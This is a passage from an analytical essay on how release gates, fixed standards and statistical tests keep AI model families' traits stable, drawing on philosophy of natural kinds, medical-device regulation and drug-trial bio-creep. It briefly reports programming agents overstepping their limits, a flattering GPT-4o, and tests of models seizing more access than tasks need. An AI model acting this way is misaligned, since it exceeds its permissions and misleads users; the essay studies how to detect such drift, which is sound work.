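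Slater distinguishes this from *instance stability*, in which an individual that has the properties tends to keep them. A model with fixed parameters has high instance stability, but that is no reason to expect a skilful model to be honest.

Cliquish stability also has to survive changes in circumstances. In a simplified version of Slater's notation, [φ] means having the cluster, and [φ₁], [φ₂] and so on mean having various parts of it. He requires that, for many of these parts,

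if *p* were the case, [φᵢ] would still make [φ] probable,

where *p* is any change that is relevant to the inquiry and compatible with the laws of nature and with the connection itself. For a model family, *p* might be a different mix of training data or a larger base model. If honesty and skill went together in three releases by luck, they might not do so after such a change.

Whether a gate keeps traits together depends on how it combines its tests. Suppose half of all candidates are honest, half are skilful, and the two traits are independent, so a quarter of candidates have both. If a candidate must pass every test, only this quarter is released, and every released model is both honest and skilful.

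Now suppose that the developer awards one point for each trait and requires an average of at least half a point, so it rejects only the candidates that have neither trait. Two thirds of the released models are honest, but only half of the skilful ones are. The unskilful ones are all honest, because otherwise they would have failed. The traits were unrelated among the candidates, but averaging the scores makes them negatively correlated among the released models.

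Reynolds makes a related criticism of a proposed test of general intelligence that gives equal weight to each of ten domains. A system that scored 90 percent for processing speed and zero for long-term memory storage would get nine points for its speed, as though this made up for being unable to retain anything new.

Reynolds suggests unequal weights, for example 14 percent for reasoning, 7 percent for long-term storage and 6 percent for speed. With these weights, a gain in one ability can still offset a loss in another. A fall of three points in reasoning would cancel out a rise of seven points in speed. A model that scored zero in long-term storage and perfectly in everything else would receive 93 out of 100. Reynolds also proposes a separate index of durable learning, which would expose the missing ability. A developer can similarly take an important trait out of the average and make it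 a condition of release.

Requiring a pass on every test can reject most candidates, even when they are likely to pass each one. If there are 20 independent tests and a candidate has a 95 percent chance of passing each, its chance of passing all of them is only 36 percent. This gives developers a reason to set strict requirements for only a few traits and to weigh the others against each other.

OpenAI's process in May 2025 was a mixture of this kind. Every release under such a process meets all the required safety standards, but usefulness, honesty and style can be traded for one another. OpenAI declined one potential trade, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more persistent and less restrained than its predecessor.

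Even a gate that requires a model to pass every test connects skill and honesty only among the models that pass. A rejected candidate, or another company's model, may be skilful and dishonest. Someone who knows that a model passed therefore has reason to expect both traits, but they can't infer honesty just from seeing an unidentified model program well.

### Objections to treating the gate as a mechanism

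A critic might object that the gate lies outside the model, since a test suite and a committee do not operate inside it. By contrast, De Canson argues in *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* for a mechanism that operates inside each patient. This mechanism is the disease's pathophysiology, the disturbed process in the body, which makes the disease's symptoms, biological signs, response to treatment and likely course tend to occur together.

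Onishi and Serpico (2021) point out in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* that Boyd allowed a mechanism to be internal or external to the system whose properties it explains. A duck's predators, for example, are outside the duck but can help keep its species uniform. Whether a mechanism counts as external also depends on which system is being studied. Reynolds studies individual models and so treats external supports as part of the environment. In a study of a model family, however, the developer's release process is part of what determines which models belong to the family.

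The objection does identify a limit. If a developer publishes a model's parameters and somebody trains a copy further, the gate no longer protects any of the copy's traits. Slater points out that the properties of a type of cell may be stable in a living body but not in a dish. He would call such a cluster of properties a kind only relative to the context in which it is stable. A model family might likewise be a kind among official releases but not among all the models derived from them.

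Another objection is that the mechanism consists of people's intentions, and that the developer could drop it tomorrow. Intentions are ordinary causes, so a feedback mechanism can consist of them, but the developer's ability to drop it is a more serious problem.

Slater discusses a similar problem with the thermostat in his guest room, which he switches off when he has no guests. While it is on, the thermostat is a clear example of a homeostatic mechanism. But its presence does not explain why the room will stay warm during a visit unless there is also reason to think it will stay on. Slater imagines building a robot to switch the thermostat back on whenever it fails. That would leave the question of what keeps the robot working, and adding a second robot would raise the same question.

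Release gating faces the same regress. A board might watch the staff who run the gate, and a regulator might watch the board, but either could stop watching. OpenAI's different treatment of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 suggests that a gate's strictness can change a lot within months. Another overseer may make the gate more dependable but cannot by itself guarantee that it stays in use.

Prediction is still possible despite the regress, because the gate has to last only as long as the period being predicted. A customer who wants to know about the next version needs the developer to apply the gate only once more. A government planning ten years ahead needs much stronger assurance. Slater similarly allows that an ecologist can rely on a species' traits over a few decades even if selection is slowly splitting the species, while a biologist interested in millions of years cannot.

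*Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) raises a more philosophical objection. Boyd introduced mechanisms partly to answer the charge that people, not nature, put things into clusters. Craver replies that people also help decide what counts as one mechanism. Under Boyd's theory, doctors should divide schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to have two underlying mechanisms, and merge major and minor depression if they shared one. These classifications are objective only if there is an objective way to count mechanisms, and Craver argues that there is not.

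Onishi and Serpico divide Craver's argument into three problems, each of which has a counterpart in release gating.

| Problem | In Craver's argument | In release gating |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Which factors are parts of the mechanism? | Does the gate include the retraining that follows a failure? |
| Level of detail | How closely must two mechanisms match to be of the same kind? | Is it still the same gate after the developer raises a threshold? |
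| Matching | One set of properties can have several causes, and one cause can produce several sets | Training or added instructions can produce the same restraint |

Whether release gating is negative feedback or only selection seems to depend on the definition of "the gate". The tests and the release decision alone only select, but gating can also correct behavior if the term includes the retraining that follows a failure.

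Whether release gating is negative feedback or only selection depends partly on where one takes the gate to end. But whether a failed test led the developer to retrain the model, and whether the retraining reduced the fault, are questions of fact. People who disagree about where the gate ends can still agree on those facts, and on whether the process as a whole amounted to negative feedback.

The matching problem is easier to see in medicine. HIV causes the same illness whether a person acquires it through sexual contact or a shared syringe. Someone treating a patient may not need to know the route, but someone trying to prevent infection does. Similarly, a user may not care whether a programming agent is careful because of its training or because of added instructions, but the difference matters to someone who plans to run the model without those instructions.

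Craver also sees a regress. A cluster is supposed to be one kind because one kind of mechanism explains it, but that leaves open what makes two mechanisms the same kind. Slater notes that a species may escape this difficulty if a single continuing mechanism holds it together, because there are no separate mechanisms to compare. A model family with one developer and one continuing release process is in a similar position. The difficulty returns if the developer changes the process so much that it is no longer clearly the same process.

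Onishi and Serpico accept that human purposes help to determine kinds, but they deny that this makes kinds arbitrary, because once people choose a purpose, the world determines which classifications serve it. For example, the Japanese crabs Echizen and Matsuba differ greatly in taste and price, but they belong to the same species, and their names indicate only where they came ashore. The distinction is more useful to a cook than to a biologist, who has little use for it. The name of a model family is also a brand, and it may be more informative to a customer than to a researcher.

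Chakravartty (2022), in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, agrees that making human interests central to kinds is defensible, but argues that it is incompatible with traditional realism about kinds. We can accept his conclusion and still ask whether last year's tests are a guide to next year's model. We would have to answer him only if we wanted to show that model families are among the divisions that exist in nature regardless of human interests.

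### Stable clusters without mechanisms

Slater solves this by leaving mechanisms out of the definition. On his account, properties form a natural kind if they are cliquishly stable enough for the purposes of some field of inquiry, whatever the cause. The guest-room thermostat shows that a mechanism does not guarantee stability, and Slater also argues that stability does not require one.

The fruit fly species *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* are so alike that biologists at first thought them physically identical. They do not interbreed, so interbreeding cannot be keeping them similar. Slater suggests that the traits they inherited from a common ancestor have lasted because little has disturbed them. He considers "homeostasis" the wrong metaphor for this. It is also the wrong metaphor for a predecessor model that stays in service after a candidate fails. The predecessor's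 traits persist because nobody is changing its parameters.

Slater borrows another example from the philosopher Marc Lange. Anthropologists have held that people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A, because the small group from which they descended happened not to carry the gene for type B. This is a historical accident, but an emergency room doctor can rely on it, since nothing that might happen during treatment would make it false. A model family could similarly keep a habit from an old set of training examples for years because nobody had a reason to remove those examples.

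If Slater is right, a release gate is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model family to count as a kind. Researchers would ask whether the family's traits would stay together through the changes that matter to them. For a company planning to install the next version, those are probably routine updates. A regulator might also need to consider a rushed release or a new base model. The same family could therefore be a stable cluster for the company but not for the regulator, even if both had the same test results.

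Whether gating is selection or correction would also matter less, because either could produce the required stability, as could a careful training recipe with no gate. The distinction would still help in forecasting, because correction can handle some disturbances that would leave a developer relying on selection with no model to release.

Onishi and Serpico object that Slater's account cannot explain why we expect members of a kind to share properties that nobody has yet examined. In 2013, biologists reported that a young planthopper, a small jumping insect, had tiny gears on its hind legs that synchronized them when it jumped. They could reasonably expect other young planthoppers to have the same gears, because such a complicated structure must have a genetic, developmental or evolutionary cause that the others share. A list of properties already known to occur together does not provide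 that reason.

Slater could answer that he requires more than a list, since the properties must also stay together under changes that have not happened. But researchers cannot observe those changes, and their best evidence about them often comes from knowing what keeps the properties together. Slater accepts that mechanisms are useful evidence of this kind, though he leaves them out of the definition.

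The planthopper example also shows that a release gate explains little. If researchers discover an unexpected habit in one version of a model, they have a better reason to look for it in the next version because the two share data and training methods than because of the gate.

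## Comparison with the predecessor or with a fixed standard

Suppose the first version of a model family scored 82 on an honesty test, the current version scores 80, and a candidate to replace it scores 79. The developer tolerates a fall of up to 2 points. The candidate passes if the developer compares it with its predecessor but fails if the comparison is with the first version.

This choice affects correction as well as selection, because a developer retraining a failed candidate also needs a target score. If the reference value is always the predecessor's score, it changes with every release, so any drop that passes the test lowers the standard for the next candidate. A fixed standard, such as the first version's score or a required minimum, stays the same across releases.

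### Twenty-five releases with and without a gate

An invented example shows how much this matters. The first version of a family scores 80 for some trait, and the developer's tests measure the trait without error, which no real test does. Each candidate's score differs from its predecessor's by a random amount. These differences follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2 points, as might happen if they were side effects of changes staff made for other reasons. When a candidate fails, the developer makes another from the same predecessor, repeating this until one passes.

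Without a gate, the steps accumulate, but some cancel out, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of releases. After 25 releases the standard deviation is 2 × √25 = 10 points, and about a third of such families would be more than 10 points from where they began.

Now suppose that the developer uses a *two-sided gate*, which rejects departures in either direction. It compares each candidate with its predecessor and has a tolerance of 2 points. About 32 percent of candidates fail. The steps that pass follow a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve without its tails. If the cuts are *a* standard deviations on either side of the average, the variance shrinks by the factor

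1 − 2*a*φ(*a*) / [2Φ(*a*) − 1],

where φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and Φ(*a*) is the share of the curve that lies below *a*. Here *a* is 1, because the tolerance equals one standard deviation. Since φ(1) is about 0.242 and Φ(1) is about 0.841, the factor is about 0.291. The standard deviation of an accepted step is therefore 2 × √0.291, or about 1.08 points, and after 25 releases the spread is about 5.4 points.

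The gate has roughly halved the drift but has not capped it. After 100 releases the spread would be 10.8 points. Every candidate can pass while the family moves away from its starting point, because the developer never compares the newest model with the oldest. In the worst case, each version scores 2 points less than the one before, and the trait falls from 80 to 30 in 25 releases.

With a fixed standard of 80 and the same tolerance, no release can be more than 2 points from the standard. The gate also tends to bring a displaced trait back toward the standard, even if the developer only accepts and rejects candidates. If the current version scores 82, the next release must score between 78 and 82, so it can only stay level or fall, and on average it falls by about 1.4 points. A gate that compared each release with its predecessor would accept equal rises and falls from 82, so it would not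 have this tendency. Under the fixed standard, the spread stops growing at about 1.1 points.

This would require the developer to train about 41 candidates on average to get 25 releases, compared with about 37 under the two-sided gate that uses the predecessor.

The difference is larger if something pushes the trait in one direction. Suppose the average step is a fall of 1 point, perhaps because the people who judge answers slightly prefer less candid ones. Over 25 releases, the trait would fall by 25 points without a gate and by about 7 points under the two-sided predecessor gate. Under the fixed standard, it still could not fall by more than 2 points, although the developer would have to reject more candidates.

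The increase in overstepping by OpenAI's programming agents may be an example of this. Overstepping grew in both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and each increase may have been tolerable by itself. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.4 Thinking on the same test would measure the total increase.

### Gates that reject only falls

Few developers would reject a model because it had become much better at mathematics. For abilities like this they use a one-sided gate.

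In the example, a one-sided gate that compares each candidate with its predecessor rejects only steps below −2. The accepted steps no longer average zero, because the gate has removed large falls and kept large rises. Their average is

2 × φ(1) / Φ(1) = 2 × 0.242 / 0.841 ≈ 0.58 points.

After 25 releases the score has risen by about 14 points on average, entirely because of the lopsided rule. Nobody has tried to raise the score, and the typical candidate is no better than its predecessor.

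| Gate | Average change after 25 releases | Spread after 25 releases | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | No limit |
| Two-sided, predecessor | 0 | 5.4 | 50 up or down |
| Two-sided, fixed standard | 0 | 1.1 | 2 up or down |
| One-sided, predecessor | Up 14.4 | 7.9 | 50 down, no limit up |

The example does not account for the maximum score on a real test. A family that starts at 80 out of 100 can rise 14 points but not many more, and its steps would become smaller near the top.

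A steady rise in a trait is welcome when more of it is always better, but many traits are best at some intermediate level. For example, a model should keep a correct answer when a user contradicts it, but a model that rarely changes its mind is stubborn. If the developer scores only firmness and uses a one-sided gate, the family may become steadily more stubborn while its test results improve. A second test that scores whether the model accepts valid corrections would catch this. Two one-sided tests that penalize opposite errors can together prevent most of the drift that a two-sided gate would prevent.

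A one-sided gate is less reliable at preventing decline than the 14-point rise suggests. If proposed steps lower the score by 1 point on average, the gate's upward bias almost exactly cancels the decline. If they lower it by 2 points, the accepted steps still lower it by 0.4 on average, and the family loses about 10 points in 25 releases. A fixed minimum of 78 would prevent this, but it would not limit how far the score could rise.

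A tolerance set as a percentage of the predecessor's rate compounds over successive releases. The 40 percent rise in forbidden sexual content that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol was tiny in absolute terms. But if ten successive releases each added 40 percent, the share would reach about 1.4 percent of responses, 29 times the original. OpenAI's safety bar limits the total increase if it stays in place, whereas comparing each release only with its predecessor would not.

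### A simulation with medical software

Makers of diagnostic software have the same problem. A program that learns from data can learn more as patient records accumulate, but an update may also be worse than the version it replaces. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved only programs that stayed the same after approval, and any update needed its own review. In 2019 the agency proposed that a manufacturer could agree on a procedure with it in advance and then release any update that passed.

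*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) investigated what such a procedure should use as its reference. The researchers simulated programs that sort patients into sick and healthy, running each simulation 50 times. They scored each program on *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it identifies, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. The manufacturer had to demonstrate this with a statistical test on new patients.

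In one simulation, performance slowly declined over successive updates. Each update scored 0.025 lower than the previously approved version on one measure and 0.0125 higher on the other, and the measure that declined alternated from one update to the next. Each update was acceptable compared with its predecessor, but after two updates both measures were 0.0125 lower than at the start.

When the rule compared each update with the latest approved version, specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719, and sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715. Both losses exceeded the 0.05 that the rule tolerated in a single update. Comparing each update with the first model instead held specificity at 0.778. That rule stopped the decline early because it rejected any update that was worse than the first model on both measures. It approved about two versions in a typical run, compared with about ten under the other rule.

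The ranking reversed in another simulation, in which the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved for ten rounds at a time. Specificity rose from 0.697 to 0.801 when updates were compared with the latest approved version, but only to 0.749 when they were compared with the first model.

| Rule | Final specificity, slow deterioration | Final specificity, alternating updates |
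|---|---|---|
| Keep the first model | 0.787 | 0.697 |
| Compare with the first model | 0.778 | 0.749 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.719 | 0.801 |
| Compare with all approved versions | 0.781 | 0.799 |

The first-model rule did badly here because the programs were soon much better than the first model. Nearly any update still beat it, including updates that lost most of the recent gains, and the rule approved about 43 versions in a typical run. A fixed minimum score for a model family has the same weakness. If the family's score has risen from 80 to 94, a minimum of 78 allows it to fall 16 points in one release.

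Comparison with a fixed standard limits how far a trait can move from that standard, but this may not help users who have become accustomed to something better. Comparison with the predecessor protects recent gains but allows small losses to accumulate over many releases.

### Comparison with every approved version

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with all previously approved versions. Including the oldest versions prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, and including the newest takes recent gains into account. For a single score, this amounts to a comparison with the best version so far. With a tolerance of 2 points, a family that had reached 94 could not fall below 92, and one whose best score was 80 could not fall below 78.

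More comparisons create more opportunities for error, so the procedure tests the update against earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. It also limits bad approvals, in which the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one earlier approved version. The procedure uses part of an error budget whenever it starts testing an update and recovers that part later, which keeps the expected number of bad approvals below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. In a variant, a manufacturer can earn a larger budget by showing that a version is clearly superior to the previous benchmark.

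Both forms worked about as well as the better simple rule in each of the two simulations above, but they delay good updates. In another simulation, every update the manufacturer proposed improved both measures by 4 percentage points over the current version. All the rules that allowed updates eventually reached a specificity of about 0.80, but at different speeds. Averaged over the whole period, specificity was 0.790 when every update went through, 0.770 under comparison with the latest approved version, 0.753 under comparison with all approved versions, and 0.757 under the variant. Under the slower rules, patients would have spent longer with an inferior program while a better one waited for approval.

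The delay did more harm when the manufacturer retrained the same program on a growing dataset. Average specificity was 0.858 under the all-versions rule, compared with 0.928 when the regulator approved every update. But approving every update would have given no protection if the updates had been bad.

The remedy also depends on a better version staying better. Feng and colleagues simulated patients who changed over time so that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. Average specificity was 0.687 under the all-versions rule, lower than the 0.711 from keeping the first model. Questions to a chatbot change too, so a developer cannot assume that its old models would still rank as they did on last year's questions.

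Feng and colleagues concede that their procedures cannot protect against bad updates indefinitely without giving up a lot of performance. They suggest that human experts could do a full analysis every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

The all-versions rule also blocks some trade-offs that an AI developer may consider worthwhile, such as making an agent slightly less persistent but much better at respecting limits. If every ability has to stay close to its all-time best, each new best raises the minimum for later releases. A developer might accept that for a handful of traits and compare the rest only with the predecessor.

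### Bio-creep in drug trials

The idea behind these simulations came from drug trials. A *non-inferiority trial* tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the existing one. Such a treatment can be worth having if it's cheaper or has fewer side effects. *Bio-creep* occurs when a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard of comparison for the next generation of trials, and effectiveness declines over time (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*). Feng and colleagues credit the term to a 2008 paper by the statistician Thomas Fleming.

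*Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* illustrates the process with four successive trials. Treatment A is 10 percent less effective than the original standard of care, and treatments B, C and D are 20, 30 and 40 percent less effective. Each treatment that is accepted becomes the comparator for the next trial. Doctors could then prescribe D even though no trial had compared it with the original treatment.

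The size of the tolerance does not solve this. Regulators typically aim for a margin that preserves at least half of the existing drug's effect, according to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*. Such a margin is meant to limit the loss in one trial, but if three successive drugs each kept exactly half of the previous drug's effect, the third would have only an eighth of the original effect.

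Trials can also make two treatments look more alike than they are. If 10 percent of participants switch to the other group's treatment, and researchers still analyse everyone by the group they were assigned to, the chance of accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. A developer would make a similar mistake by comparing two models behind the same safety filter.

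One proposed remedy is to keep the original evidence in the comparison. *A victim of its own progress* discusses migraine-prevention drugs, several of which work in similar ways. If drug B is compared only with drug A, and drug C only with drug B, small losses may go unnoticed. The article therefore recommends basing the tolerance at least partly on the trials that compared the older drug with a placebo.

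Researchers can sometimes avoid a chain of comparisons. To find how far a course of treatment can be shortened, *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* compares all the lengths in one trial. Testing a slightly shorter course, adopting it, and then testing a shorter one still would invite bio-creep.

Another option is to include a placebo group, which gives every trial the same fixed reference point. The European Medicines Agency has suggested this wherever possible, though according to *Through the looking glass* its aim was to ensure that a trial could distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A placebo group would often be unethical, because some patients would go without a treatment known to work.

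AI developers can make these comparisons more easily than drug researchers, because they can keep the parameters of every old version and run them all on today's tests without leaving any patient untreated. They need to rerun the old models because old scores are not a reliable baseline. For example, GPT-5.5's self-harm score changed between two system cards.

A reference also has to be worth matching. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* points out that showing two new therapies are equivalent teaches researchers little if neither has good evidence behind it. Similarly, if a developer had made the flattering version of GPT-4o its permanent standard for personality, matching that standard would have kept later models flattering.

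### Reference values in regulation

The FDA's proposal became US law in December 2022, when Congress gave medical device manufacturers the option of a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes future changes to a device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test them, and their likely effects. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

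Many medical devices reach the US market because the manufacturer has shown that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, the *predicate*. If the predicate has changed under such a plan, the U.S. Code permits comparison only with the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes. An updated version that the agency has not reviewed as a whole therefore cannot become the standard for the next device.

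The reference stays fixed between applications but can change once the regulator has reviewed the device again. In an earlier edition of its guidance, the FDA explained that a device with changes made under a plan can serve as a predicate once the agency has cleared it in a later application. The agency does not intend to reassess whether each change was adequate, but it does need to understand how the device now performs.

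As a rough illustration, suppose the developer in the 25-release example resets the standard to the current model's score every five releases and holds it fixed in between. The spread after 25 releases is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 for a permanent standard and 5.4 for comparison with the predecessor. The largest possible change is 10 points. Resetting the standard less often reduces the drift further, but the developer keeps an outdated standard for longer.

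A good plan should also deal with small losses that add up. StarFish Medical, which helps manufacturers develop devices, advises that the risk assessment compare the modified model with the original and cover the combined effect of all changes. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A new general-purpose model would be hard to fit into such a plan because its developer could not list in advance everything that retraining might alter.

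The European Union's provision for general-purpose models serves a different purpose. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, before they put a model on the market.

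A model can go through a lighter process if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*. The developer makes this judgment separately for each risk, and three conditions apply:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant quick tests of ability, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
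- The developer knows of no other difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

The EU provision is a one-sided gate. It detects when a model has become more capable of something dangerous, whereas an ordinary regression test, such as one on programming ability, detects when a model has become less capable. Failing it does not block a release, but the developer must then carry out the parts of the assessment from which a similarly safe model is exempt, such as an evaluation by independent experts.

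Samwald and colleagues also restrict which models can serve as the reference. The model must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

Without this restriction, a developer could exempt model B because it resembled model A, then model C because it resembled model B, and so on, while the models slowly became more dangerous. The restriction seems to prevent such a chain, though the code does not explicitly forbid it. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped for the models that relied on it. This implies that a model with a reduced assessment has not been through the full process and cannot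 itself be a reference.

The reference model can also be one trained alongside the new model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, gives the hypothetical example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can demonstrate that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it has little more to do for them. Sonnet and Haiku then both rely directly on the full assessment of Opus rather than on another exempted model.

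A developer can still put model B through the full assessment and use it as a new, more capable reference. B would then have to meet a standard that does not depend on A. Developers who sign the code define measurable levels of risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain which levels are acceptable and why. But they write these levels themselves and can revise them. If they do revise them, they must record how and why and give the European AI Office the new version.

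### Behaviour specifications as standards

Risk levels cover severe harms and leave out most of what users notice about a model. For tone, candour and helpfulness, the obvious candidate for a fixed standard is a written specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Its requirements don't depend on what the last model did, so OpenAI could set aside GPT-5.5's lower score on hateful content once it found that the score was due to translations its rules allowed. Under the EU code, developers also have to report such a specification to the AI Office. The specification has to include the principles the model should follow, how to prioritize them when they conflict, and the topics on which the model should refuse.

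However, a specification can serve as a reference value only after someone has turned it into tests with a pass mark. For example, if a rule forbids flattery, a model that flatters users in 3 percent of conversations and a successor that does so in 5 percent both break it. The rule does not specify how much flattery should stop a release, so staff have to choose a limit or fall back on the predecessor's score.

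Developers also revise their specifications, and the effect depends on why. Turning a thermostat down from 21 to 19 degrees changes the room's temperature, but the thermostat is still working. Similarly, if a developer rewrites its specification to make its models more willing to discuss medicine and trains the next model to match, the trait changes because the developer wanted it to. A researcher who used the old model to predict the new one would be wrong about this trait, but could have corrected the prediction by reading the revision.

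The developer might instead notice that its latest model is more willing to discuss medicine than the specification allows, decide that users seem happy, and rewrite the specification to fit. This removes the discrepancy by changing the reference rather than the model. Hacking described the same loop in classifications of people, where the description changes to suit the people it describes.

A formula covers the cases in between. Let *r* be the standard and *x* the score of the newest release, and suppose that after each release the developer changes the standard to

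*r* + *k*(*x* − *r*).

If *k* is 0, the standard is fixed. If *k* is 1, the standard becomes the latest model's score, which is the same as comparison with the predecessor. With *k* at 0.1 and a tolerance of 2 points, each release can move the standard by at most 0.2 points, so 25 releases can move it by at most 5 points, compared with 50 when *k* is 1. A developer that moves the standard slightly toward each new model's score can therefore slow drift a great deal, but it no longer has a permanent limit on drift.

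An outsider who sees only the current specification and the current model can't tell whether the developer changed the model to fit the specification or the specification to fit the model, because the two agree in either case. The dates and reasons for each revision would help, and the EU code requires developers to include a record of changes when they update their reports to the AI Office. Developers could also keep the tests they wrote for the old specification. If the new model fails those tests only where the developer had already announced a change, the developer probably revised the specification first.

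## How small a regression the tests can detect

The example of 25 releases assumed that tests measure a trait without error. Real scores vary by chance, because a developer can try only some of the questions that users might ask, and a model may answer the same question differently each time. A candidate that is as good as its predecessor will usually score a little higher or lower. A gate may therefore block a candidate that is no worse than its predecessor, or release a worse one that scored well by chance.

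A developer can measure how much scores vary by testing a model against itself. Kaplan (2026) calls this a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan put the same 180 questions twice to each of 40 versions and settings of two small open models. The questions tested whether a model would take more resources or access than its task required. Scores from the two rounds typically differed by about 3 points, although nothing had changed. The difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the number of false alarms expected at the usual 5 percent threshold.

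A model's answers can vary between runs even when it always chooses its most likely next word. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 questions with identical settings, and 1.3 percent of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Computers round the numbers they add, and a tiny rounding difference can change one word and then everything after it. Different hardware or software changed up to 2.8 percent of the answers, but the average score never moved by more than 0.14 points.

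### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a developer gives the same *n* prompts to both models. Let *b* be the number that only the predecessor passes, and *c* the number that only the candidate passes. The candidate's score has then fallen by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and the *standard error*, the typical size of the random error in that figure, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

With 1,000 prompts, of which 50 got worse answers and 50 got better ones, the standard error of the score difference is √100/1000, or 1 point. If 55 answers had become worse and 45 better, the candidate would have scored 1 point lower. But two equally good models that disagreed on 100 prompts would differ by at least 1 point more than a third of the time, so a test of this size can't distinguish a one-point regression from chance.

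Using the same prompts for both models makes the standard error of the difference between their scores much smaller. If each model passed 80 percent of its own separate set of 1,000 prompts, that error would be about 1.8 points. With a shared set, much of the luck in choosing prompts cancels out, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison generally for this reason. Someone who has only the two averages from a system card cannot calculate *b* and *c*, and has to use the larger error.

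Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, published in 1947, which ignores every prompt on which the models agree. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, so the developer only has to check whether one model is right more often than chance would explain. In one experiment, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stored some intermediate results less precisely scored 0.79 points lower than the original. The two versions disagreed on about 2,280 questions, and the original was right on about 1,240 of them. Chance alone would favor the original this strongly less than twice in 100,000 tries.

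The same change lowered the score of the larger Llama 3.3 70B by only 0.3 points on about 20,000 questions. Kübler and colleagues still detected the drop, but less securely, because it was significant at the 5 percent level under only two of their three ways of combining the results.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides a formula that a developer can use to work out in advance how many prompts it needs. A fall must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual significance level. If the two models disagree on a tenth of the prompts, detecting a fall of 2.8 points with that probability takes 1,000 prompts, and detecting a fall of 1 point takes about 7,800. Halving the smallest detectable fall takes four times as many prompts.

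### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

Noise can also make a gate pass a candidate whose true fall exceeds the tolerance, or block one whose true fall is within it. The table shows how often a candidate would pass under two rules, with a tolerance of 2 points and a standard error of 1 point. The first rule compares the measured fall with the tolerance. The second requires the developer to show with 95 percent confidence that the true fall is less than 2 points, so the measured fall must be below about 0.4 points.

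| True fall | Passes if the measured fall is 2 points or less | Passes only if a fall of 2 points can be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 64% |
| 1 point | 84% | 26% |
| 2 points | 50% | 5% |
| 3 points | 16% | Under 1% |

The first rule releases about one in six of the candidates that are 3 points worse than the predecessor. The second, which resembles the rule in the simulations of medical software, protects users much better but rejects more than a third of the candidates that are as good as the predecessor. A larger test removes most of this tradeoff. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error is half a point, and about 99 percent of equally good candidates would pass the stricter rule.

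Some developers may instead block a candidate only if its score falls by a statistically significant amount. With 1,000 prompts, a candidate that was truly 1 point worse would pass such a gate about three times in four. "No significant regression" may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect one. Kaplan proposes that testers who find no change also report how large a change they could have missed.

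Drops too small to detect in one release can become detectable over several. If each of five releases loses 1 point, the fifth scores 5 points below the original. The fifth version and the original would probably disagree on more prompts than consecutive versions do, but even if they disagreed on 300 out of 1,000, the 5-point drop would be almost three standard errors. This is another reason to keep old versions and test new candidates against them.

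Tests of conduct are often much smaller than tests of knowledge. Kaplan's 180 questions were 30 questions in six wordings each. Because answers to different wordings of one question tend to agree, Kaplan counted only the 30 questions as independent evidence. The smallest change the test could reliably detect was about 3 points in a model that almost always answered acceptably, and 6.5 to 11 points in models whose answers varied more. For a set of 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points, so that set could easily miss a fall in refusals from 87 to 77 percent.

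Another AI model judged the answers, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16 percent of the variability, so a better judge would not have helped much. Adding questions would have helped more, because most of the remaining variability came from the tested models themselves.

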